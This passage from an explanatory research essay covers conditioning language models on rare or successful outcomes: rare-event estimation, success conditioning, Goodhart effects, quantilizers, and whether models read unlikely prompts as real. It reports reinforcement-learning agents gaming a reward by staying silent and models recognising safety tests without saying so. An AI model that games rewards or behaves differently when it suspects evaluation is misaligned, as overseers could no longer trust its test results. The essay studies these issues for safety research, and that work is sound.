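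These experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of each other. Wu and Hilton also used the known answers to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which is impossible when the probability is unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate them. Parulekar and Liu's alternative reaches the rare event through a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps that each succeed a tenth of the time give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third.

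*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to complete answers. The researchers add a direction to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. Such rare answers are easy to miss. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 answers per request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them, though the judge's own rare mistakes would raise that number. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. If rare predictions in general are this sensitive, what a model writes under an unlikely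 condition may depend heavily on how the user phrases that condition.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to forecast the worst cases in a large one. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each request shows some unwanted behavior, then look at how the highest of these probabilities changes as the set grows. Extreme value theory suggests that −log(highest probability) should shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the cutoff for the top 1% of requests is e^−20 and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is e^−10. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts e^−5 for the top 0.01% and e^−2.5 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 1,000 requests would then produce the behavior about once in 22,000 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 12.

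In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts of the worst case were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The researchers forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond their test set using only its ten highest values, so the results depend on which requests the set contains. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution, which is false if a user writes prompts about a world unlike any in the test set.

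Any such estimate depends on the choice of distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, without access to the models' internals. Their estimates change with the method used to generate prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

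All these methods estimate q in the chain rule, the model's own probability of producing a rare output. They can reveal that a model almost never produces an output the user wants, or that it produces an unwanted one more often than expected. None of them can determine whether q is close to p, because that requires knowing how often the output should occur.

### Simple behavior in new situations

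Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal Bayesian predictor makes a particular kind of error in new situations. Their predictor imitates people using Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the people's behavior so far. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight, which favors simple explanations. The predictor then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the data.

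Any program that fits the data well can be changed to switch to some other behavior after an event E that has never happened before. If describing E and the new behavior takes Δ extra bits, the changed program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Past data doesn't change that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. When E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of roughly 2^−Δ or more to the new behavior, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

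Reinforcement learning can exploit an imitator's errors on rare actions, because the usual KL penalty keeps the trained system close to the imitator but not necessarily close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator and the trained system each press it with probability 0.5%. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats, and the divergence of the system from the imitator is zero. But the divergence of the system from the people is infinite, because the system sometimes does something they never do.

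Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, a system can switch to earning nearly the maximum reward with about Δ bits of divergence from the imitator. Most of the divergence occurs at the start, since the imitator assigns high probability to the new behavior continuing once it has begun. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly. If the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, the behavior that nearly maximizes it may be dangerous.

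Conditioning can amplify the same error without any further training. Suppose one in 2^20 real texts contains a researcher's solution to a problem. An otherwise perfect model gives a probability of 2^−15 to a strange text that never occurs in reality but passes the user's test for success. This adds only about 0.00003 nats to the model's total error, but among the outputs that pass the test, the strange text appears 32 times as often as the real solutions.

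Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model by training agents that started from the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. Each agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies, written by Mixtral itself, sounded positive. Over the whole conversation, an agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats, depending on the run. The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing back, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. Most of their divergence from Mixtral came from the first few silences. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching to be better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

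A policy that diverges from the original model by 10 nats could be doing something that model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They are guessing, because they didn't count such conversations in Mixtral's training data. Web text also contains broken transcripts and blank templates, so a model that occasionally produces silence could be predicting web text accurately even if it imitates teachers poorly.

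The theorem's assumptions fit neural networks less well. Solomonoff induction penalizes programs for length but not for running time. The proof relies on a program that searches for a policy with high reward, which may be short to write but impossible to run in practice, and a network with limited computation may never represent it. Even short programs can have very low weight. A 100-byte program is 800 bits long, and a 20-bit condition can't make something with a probability of 2^−800 likely. The silent teacher needed at most 20 nats, or 29 bits, because silence is much simpler than a search for reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general. It better supports a weaker claim, that a predictor can give too much probability to simple behavior and that optimization will find it.

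One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible explanations of people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. The explanations usually assign somewhat different probabilities, so the lowest ones sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that with such a scheme, an event that is extremely unlikely when people act stays unlikely when the imitator acts.

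Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a large language model. It would also be least useful for the most ambitious conditions, such as a textbook from the year 4000. The credible explanations would predict very different text, so the imitator would usually ask for help, and the people it asked wouldn't know the answer either.

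## Does conditioning on success select for skill or for luck?

Suppose someone can choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a risky one that gives 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The safe action's average reward is five times as high. But every record with a reward of 10 contains the risky action, so a model conditioned on that reward always picks the risky action and gets 1 on average. More data wouldn't help, because the prediction that anyone who received 10 took the risk is already correct. The mistake is using that prediction to choose an action, because the reward of 10 also depended on luck, which the action doesn't control.

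Luck does no harm when success depends only on the finished text. If a trusted program verifies a proof, it doesn't matter whether a lucky guess led to it, since rejection sampling keeps the whole text, including the guess. Luck matters when success depends on something outside the text, such as whether a research plan worked or an investment paid off. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) similarly distinguishes good actions from lucky responses by the environment. Successful records reflect both, but imitation can reproduce only the actions. The environment adds no luck when each action has a fixed result, as when a model adds a token to a text.

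A long run of successes is better evidence of skill than one large success, because selecting for one large success may favor whoever took the biggest risk. Suppose one forecaster in 10,000 gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and the rest only guess. Among forecasters with ten correct answers in a row, only about 3% are skilled, because there are so many guessers, but among those with twenty in a row, 93% are skilled. Each further correct answer multiplies the odds of skill by 1.8.

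### Acting on a desired score

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem when they began training models to act by predicting what a successful player would do. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of play. Before each action, the record gives the total reward still to come, and the network learns to predict the action from that total and what has happened so far. A user enters a high total, and the network predicts the next action of a player who will earn that much.

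After each action, the program subtracts the reward it received from the target, so a target of 100 becomes 97 after a reward of 3. Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading methods of its kind on Atari games and other standard tasks, although it never calculates which action is best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the target is hard to choose. If it is too low, the model may imitate mediocre play, and if it is too high, the target may match nothing in the data, as a target of 12 would in the gamble.

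Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that such requests work under three conditions. The requested score must occur in at least a share α of the records from every starting point. The environment must be nearly deterministic, departing from a fixed rule with probability at most ε at each step. And the target must fall by exactly the reward received. With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, unlimited data then guarantees

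requested score − average score obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ten steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the model falls short by at most 0.12 if a tenth of the records reach the requested score. If only one record in a million reaches it, the bound is about 10,000, which is useless because the highest possible score is 10. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 for such a rare score would require an environment that departs from its rules no more than about once in 100 million steps.

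Conditioning on success can require a lot of data even when chance plays no part. In one of the paper's examples, every action has a fixed result, but the only scores that favor the better first move appear in fewer than one record in 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Dynamic programming avoids this problem by learning the value of individual steps and combining them, so it can build a good sequence of actions that no single record contains.

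Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested this with a point that moved around a plane. The goal region gave a reward of 1, but the larger ring around it gave a penalty of 1, so random paths that reached the goal usually had a negative total score. Models conditioned on a high score never learned to earn a positive one, but they did well when the reward rose smoothly toward the goal. Dynamic programming did best on most of the benchmark datasets, though Decision Transformer did better on a set of 25 human demonstrations that were already good.

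### Separating choices from chance

Many of the early benchmarks involved little chance, which hid the problem with luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) therefore introduced three tasks with more of it. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another, a gamble, gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the training data contain both actions equally often, a third of the records with a reward of 1 come from the gamble. A model conditioned on that reward gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

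The second task was Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column. Some of the recorded players always played in that column, a strategy that wins only if the opponent doesn't block it. The third task was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the player scored 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established method that estimates the value of actions, and ESPER is the paper's own method.

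| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is uncertain because the paper's text gives its best average as 0.2, which is a win rate of 60%. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of play than with 250,000.

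Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal was reached wouldn't change one's predictions of how the environment responds. The opening gamble doesn't meet this condition, because the risky action normally pays off a tenth of the time but always does in records with a payoff of 10.

ESPER replaces the score with a number that doesn't depend on luck. One network sorts the records into groups, and a second is trained to predict the environment's responses from the group labels. The first network is trained to produce labels that don't help with that prediction but are still informative about the player's actions. ESPER then gives every record in a group the group's average score and trains a model to act on those averages. In the gamble, a perfect sorting would put safe and risky actions in separate groups, with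 averages of 5 and 1. Requesting the highest average would then produce the safe action.

This repair needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable. The researchers tested it only on numerical scores, and averaging may make less sense for other goals, such as an image of the desired result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes luck and strict data requirements as fundamental limitations of Decision Transformers.

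### Imitating success repeatedly

Many developers of language models also keep a model's successful outputs and train it to imitate them. Russo proves that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate. The gamble is consistent with this result because success there means a payoff of exactly 10. If the records contain each action half the time, conditioning raises the chance of that payoff from 5% to 10% but lowers the average payoff from 3 to 1. Russo warns that defining success by a cutoff on a continuous score can speed up improvement but can also pull the model away from the real objective.

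One can avoid the cutoff by weighting each record by its payoff. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study what happens when someone applies this rule again and again:

new probability of an action = old probability × average payoff of the action / average payoff overall

In the gamble, the probability of choosing the safe action rises from 1/2 to 5/6 after one round of conditioning on success, and to 25/26 after two. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeating the conditioning leads to the best behavior that uses only actions the original model sometimes takes.

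However, progress can be very slow. Russo gives an example in which two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even mix, one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action. The odds of choosing that action grow by about 2% per round, so reaching a 99% chance of choosing it takes 230 rounds. Slow progress is easy to detect, because Russo shows that the size of the improvement matches the size of the change in the model's behavior.

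The theory also assumes exact averages. Under that assumption, an action with a starting probability of one in a million that succeeds twice as often as every alternative becomes the most common choice after about 20 rounds. In practice, the first round's records would probably not include the action.

### Treating one's own output as evidence

A related error occurs when a model learns from someone who had information the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices, without the information behind them, gives each box a probability of one half.

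Suppose the model picks box 1. In the records, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it now predicts the prize with certainty:

P(prize | the expert chose box 1) = 1

P(prize | the model chose box 1) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, or changes made from outside. The model should then learn from what happens after its choice, but not from the fact that it made the choice. This requires knowing the causal structure, in this case that the prize's location influenced the expert's choice.

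A model that writes the entire record, including the contents of the box, makes no mistake as a predictor, because "Opened box 1, found the prize" is a typical record of the expert. The delusion matters when the next line comes from the real world, or when a reader takes the model's line for a fact. For example, a model continuing the notebook of a successful laboratory may accurately predict that the next entry reports a confirmed hypothesis, even though nobody has run the experiment.

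Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on a goal causes the same problem. For example, suppose a short road is blocked nine days out of ten, and only people who take it on an open day arrive before eight. A model conditioned on arriving before eight will infer that the road is open and recommend taking it. The model is treating the user's choice of goal as evidence about the road, which is still blocked nine days out of ten.

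The problem disappears if the model has access to everything that guided the expert, and it shrinks if the available observations reveal most of it, which Ortega and colleagues think is often the case. A user could therefore reduce the error by giving the model the information the expert would have had, but for research that nobody has done yet, the user doesn't have that information.

### Selecting on a flawed measure

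Even without luck in the environment, conditioning on success can mislead because people usually condition on a measurement of success, such as a reader's rating. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and study how average true quality changes as the required score rises.

Whether conditioning on success selects for skill or for luck depends on how fast large errors in the score become rare. The probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size if the error is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If its tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the required score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and very high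 quality is much rarer than very large errors, average quality eventually falls back to that of ordinary outputs.

In the table, quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed error follows the same curve, and the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x of at least 1.

| Share of outputs that pass | Average quality with light-tailed error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
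|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 90 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 7,900 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the one-in-a-million cutoff is a score of about 100. An error that large is rare, but even a quality of 10 is far rarer, so almost every output that passes the cutoff passes because of a large error. Since the error is independent of quality, these outputs are about as good as any others. A user who set a one-in-90 cutoff would get much better outputs with far fewer draws.

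Kwa and colleagues then looked at reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. They used one to score 16,000 outputs of a small chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. One can learn little from a sample of that size about conditions rarer than about 14 bits. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text they report scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about e^−1340, so conditioning would practically never produce it. They couldn't rule out higher scores, since they searched only a small part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences.

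Light tails also aren't enough if the error depends on quality. In an example from the paper, the measure is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs but noisy for average ones, with errors that follow a bell curve. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the average quality of high-scoring outputs stops rising. The paper gives the limit of that average as zero, but it is actually one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the noisy range, because better outputs in that range need smaller errors to pass. The researchers suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains earlier experiments in which stronger optimization against a reward model made outputs worse.

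### How much harm conditioning can add

Exact conditioning does limit how much more common a harmful output can become. For a condition c,

P(harm | c) = P(harm and c) / P(c) ≤ P(harm) / P(c)

The inequality holds because harm and c can't occur together more often than harm occurs at all. If one ordinary output in a billion is harmful, at most about one in a thousand is harmful after conditioning on a 20-bit event. But if one ordinary output in a million is harmful, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The factor 1/P(c) is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs, so the bound on harm doubles when a success takes twice as many draws to find on average.

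Jessica Taylor used the same principle in a 2016 paper to design an AI agent called a quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, such as what people would ordinarily do. MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, explains in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of choosing from the whole distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers didn't foresee, because the selection never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely. Taylor also shows that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more expected usefulness.

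The guarantee depends on exact conditioning. In the earlier example with five-digit strings of zeros and ones, exact conditioning makes each permitted string 1.9 times as likely, but token blocking makes the string 00000 sixteen times as likely. If 00000 were the harmful output, the bound would fail badly. Approximate samplers, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and training on selected outputs can violate the bound in the same way.

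The trusted distribution also has to be safe, and a model that imitates people may do harmful things more often than people do. Repetition weakens the bound too, because ten separate choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. This matters if the actions are harmless individually but dangerous together, like the lines of a malicious program. MIRI adds that quantilizers work poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

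*RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) applies quantilization to language models and concludes that the guarantees are very weak. Prompting a model is like quantilizing with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt, which is tiny for a long prompt. The conclusion is correct, but a weak guarantee doesn't imply a large danger. Most of a prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording, which has little to do with harm. The bound is weak because it covers the worst case, in which every harmful text begins with that prompt.

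### Asking for a good rating instead of the best one

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, has argued that conditioning on a rating is better than maximizing it, at least for language models. Developers would collect human ratings of texts, put each rating at the start of its text, and train a model to predict the rated texts. A user would then begin the prompt with a high rating, as one might give a chess model a strong player's rating. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce whatever people rate most highly.

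A model trained to get the highest possible rating will exploit any bias in the raters that helps. A user can instead ask for a high rating that people regularly receive. Most texts with that rating got it in ordinary ways, so the model is less likely to produce something manipulative. Asking for such a rating is essentially quantilizing with a moderate q. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, the one-in-90 cutoff likewise gave better work than the one-in-a-million cutoff. Steiner also expects conditioning to preserve more variety, which helps when someone wants several attempts to choose from.

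Steiner has several reservations about conditioning. Performance tends to be worse, because learning to predict texts at every rating is harder than learning to write highly rated ones. Conditioning also still exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested rating gets more extreme. Steiner is unsure how useful it would be for an AI that acts in the real world, where a variety of typical behavior seems less valuable. He also expects that solving the problems conditioning shares with reinforcement learning will require feedback that directly shapes how a model generalizes. Such feedback fits reinforcement learning better, because it means deliberately departing from the training distribution.

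One proposal for getting texts with ratings above the ordinary is to raise the target gradually. The model produces new texts, people rate them, and the next request is for a rating only slightly higher than the model already achieves, so no single request is extreme. Steiner doubts that this solves the problem, because the danger lies in whatever behavior earns the highest ratings, however one arrives at it. The harm bound supports that doubt, since twenty rounds that each keep the better half of the outputs can make a harmful text about a million times as likely, the same as a single 20-bit condition.

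## Does the model treat an unlikely prompt as a real observation?

Someone who types the first page of an alignment textbook dated 2050 wants the model to write the second page. But the page could also exist because a novelist wrote it, because a forum member posted it as an April Fools' joke, or because someone typed it into a language model. If one of these explanations is more likely than a real textbook, an accurate predictor will write what would follow in that case.

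### Four innocent explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for an unlikely prompt is that it comes from fiction or parody. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. Parody is easy to recognize, but serious fiction is harder, because a novelist who needs a scientific breakthrough only has to make it sound convincing. Contradictions in the prompt also make fiction more likely. For example, a video that subtly violates the laws of physics is more likely to come from an animated film than from a camera.

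A model can also treat the date as a claim by someone writing today. It then predicts a counterfactual present in which the condition holds, instead of forecasting the real future. If the only condition is that a page is dated 2050, the model will probably produce today's ideas in a futuristic setting. Even a model that could solve the problem wouldn't do so, because no present-day author it might predict has that ability.

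If the prompt states that the solution is real, setting it in a counterfactual present makes the condition less likely, since a solution is less likely to exist today than at some point in the next few decades. Strange explanations, including an AI author, then become relatively more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model might infer a present in which alignment research as a whole is further along, which could limit the strangeness. They don't choose between predicting the present and predicting the future, because the real future may contain dangerous AI authors too.

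The third explanation is that the text is a prompt. Training data includes examples of prompts, so when a page is very unlikely to be real, the most likely explanation may be that a user typed it. The accurate continuation is then more of the prompt, such as further background on the textbook or a longer question. Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to fix this for commercial reasons, since a model that extends questions without answering them is of little use. But a model trained to answer questions may treat the page as a request to imagine a textbook, which can produce the same present-day guesswork.

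It is difficult to disguise a prompt as a real page from 2050 if such a page would contain something easy to check but hard to find, such as the factors of a number that nobody can factor today. A capable model would detect incorrect factors. The prompt's writer can avoid such errors by leaving out everything that is hard to fake, but the omission may itself be evidence that the page is a prompt.

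Finally, the model may attribute the text to itself. This can happen partway through an answer, once the text includes the model's own words. The model is then predicting its own output, so any continuation it writes counts as correct, and nonsense is as accurate a prediction as a sound proof. Hubinger and colleagues want models to predict what would follow if the text appeared on the internet, regardless of who wrote it, but they are unsure whether training produces that habit.

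### Titles and dates on GPT-3.5

The 2023 paper supported these concerns with a few small tests. In the title test described earlier, GPT-3.5's output claimed a full solution to the alignment problem only when the title began with "ARC Technical Report". Without that label, the output denied there was a full solution, which was a reasonable prediction of what such an article would have said at the time. The researchers used the first output for each prompt, at a setting that always picks the most likely token. An earlier example used a future date instead of the label, but they removed it after concluding that the effect wasn't clearly real.

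They also gave a GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether the articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it accepted under earlier dates, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and a report on snow in New York dated July, so it may not have been judging authenticity in any useful sense. The researchers "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction, and called for more study. They had also noticed that when they asked the model for text from a future date, it used "today" to mean the actual present.

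### Where a model's present ends

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this more carefully in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's present. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. Base models therefore distinguish past years from future ones, at least in their grammar.

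Stating a different year in the prompt barely moves that boundary. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, OLMo2-1B, with the current year in its instructions, then tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The model named the year it had been given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the instructions put the year at 2223, it answered 2223 but switched tenses at 2023. Among the other models, verb tense followed the prompt for 53.3% of the years in the best, Qwen3.5-27B, and for less than 40% in the rest. Verb tense is a narrow test, but we would expect this mismatch from a present-day author pretending to write in another year.

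Models' reports of their own training cutoffs are also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff dates that developers publish alongside the ones in models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, nine months before the date its developer published. A model that places its cutoff too early may treat recent events as future ones.

A model's answers are easier to score when it is asked to write from an earlier date, because the outcomes are known. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and others only after every model's had. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets. It closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score, which is the squared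 difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It closed 91% of the gap in business, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, where news coverage is heavy.

Later questions might be harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data didn't cover it. On events that neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Models trained for reasoning avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). A model's answers can apparently draw on what it learned later even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

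The evidence on forecasting from an imagined later date is mixed. *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024) used models whose training data ended in September 2021 and asked for stories in which characters look back on events of 2022. GPT-4 predicted major Academy Award winners and economic trends better this way than when asked directly. But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models do better with direct questions than with scripts. With scripts, the median Brier scores of 12 models ranged from 0.184 to 0.305, and two did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

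*Time-R1* (2025) uses a more explicit instruction, asking the model to write news from the perspective of a future date, "not as a prediction from the present". The same prompt also instructs the model to avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios, which would exclude most of what a user wants when conditioning on a rare outcome.

### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

A model trained only on old text can be tested on later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. They then measured how improbable descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model, in bits per byte of text. The descriptions were more improbable for events after the cutoff, with the increase especially clear in the 1950s and 1960s before it leveled off.

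Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise. They also asked the models to explain and date events. TypewriterLM's best version did this for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, while talkie's chat version did it for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after. Both models clearly respond differently to text about events after their cutoffs, although TypewriterLM also fails on most events before its cutoff.

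When asked to describe 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships that take ten days from London to New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. This resembles a nineteenth-century writer's idea of the future rather than an extrapolation from the end of the model's data, since the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930.

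The model also predicts that there will be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But Levine and colleagues found that it had learned some facts about World War II and the founding of the United Nations from later text that leaked into its training data. Its forecast doesn't reflect those facts and instead resembles what an optimistic author of the period might have written. A current model asked about 2050 could likewise produce a typical author's guess instead of the best prediction it could make.

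### Recognizing a staged scene

Developers test models' safety by putting them in invented situations, and these tests also provide data on how easily models recognize an artificial prompt. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

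Models mention suspecting a test much less often than they can confirm the suspicion when asked. In alignment tests, 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's reasoning samples, depending on the group of tests, included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that its model comments on being tested about as rarely in most safety tests as in ordinary use, but warns that the model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that, for each of six open-weight models, a simple classifier reading the internal activations had a more than 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt above a random real one.

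Suspecting a test is closely related to suspecting fiction. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores a model at least 7 out of 10 for test awareness if the model, without being told, calls its situation a role play or a fictional scene.

Most of these models had been trained as assistants, and a test of their behavior differs from a page of an imaginary textbook. But the textbook prompt is at least as artificial, and its content reveals this even if the format is perfect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable in high-stakes tests, because nobody yet uses models for those tasks and a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

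### Adding corroborating detail

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on more observations to rule out fiction. The prompt could show the textbook online on several days, none of them April 1, along with technical reviews, reports from reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers.

Added context can make an artificial scene much more convincing. Williams and colleagues simulated coding sessions in which one model invented the results of another model's commands. A third model saw each simulated session alongside the real one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original conversation, the matching code, past command results and read-only network access, which is close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. But that context came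 from records of ordinary work, and nobody has such records from a world that solved alignment.

Without real records, every added detail also makes the whole condition less probable. Suppose that among a billion texts, the textbook's title fits one real textbook, 1,000 parodies and four prompts typed by users. Each corroborating detail independently has a 50% chance of appearing with a real textbook or a prompt, and a 5% chance of appearing with a parody. The table compares the three explanations as details are added.

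| Details | Improbability of the whole condition | Real textbook | Parody | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 bits | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 28.0 bits | 6.7% | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 31.5 bits | 19.6% | 2.0% | 78.4% |
| 6 | 33.6 bits | 20.0% | 0.02% | 80.0% |

The first four details nearly rule out parody and make a real textbook almost 200 times as probable as before. The last two make the prompt about 2 bits less probable but barely change the probability of a real textbook, because the remaining alternative is just as likely to produce such details. An AI author trying to deceive readers would cause the same difficulty.

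Too much corroboration can make a prompt less convincing. A user who wants a prompt to look real will tend to include every endorsement available, while real books rarely get them all. If each detail appears in 90% of prompts and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of a real textbook peaks at about 4% after two details and falls below 1% after six. A detail helps if the intended world would produce it more often than any of its rivals would, but such details become harder to find as the easy rivals are ruled out.

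### Dates and web addresses in the training text

Another proposal is to label each training text with its date and web address. Hubinger and colleagues would insert these labels at random points in the text, so that a user could also have the model predict the likely date and address of a given passage. To request future research, the user would type a label for a post on a particular forum in 2050. If the model treats the label as accurate, the label would rule out a parody on another site or a page written today.

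A label is still only an observation, and someone could have faked or mistyped it, so the proposal requires developers to train only on genuine labels and to make that commitment obvious in the data. Users could later type false labels without harm, as long as the model has learned to predict the training data and not whatever users type.

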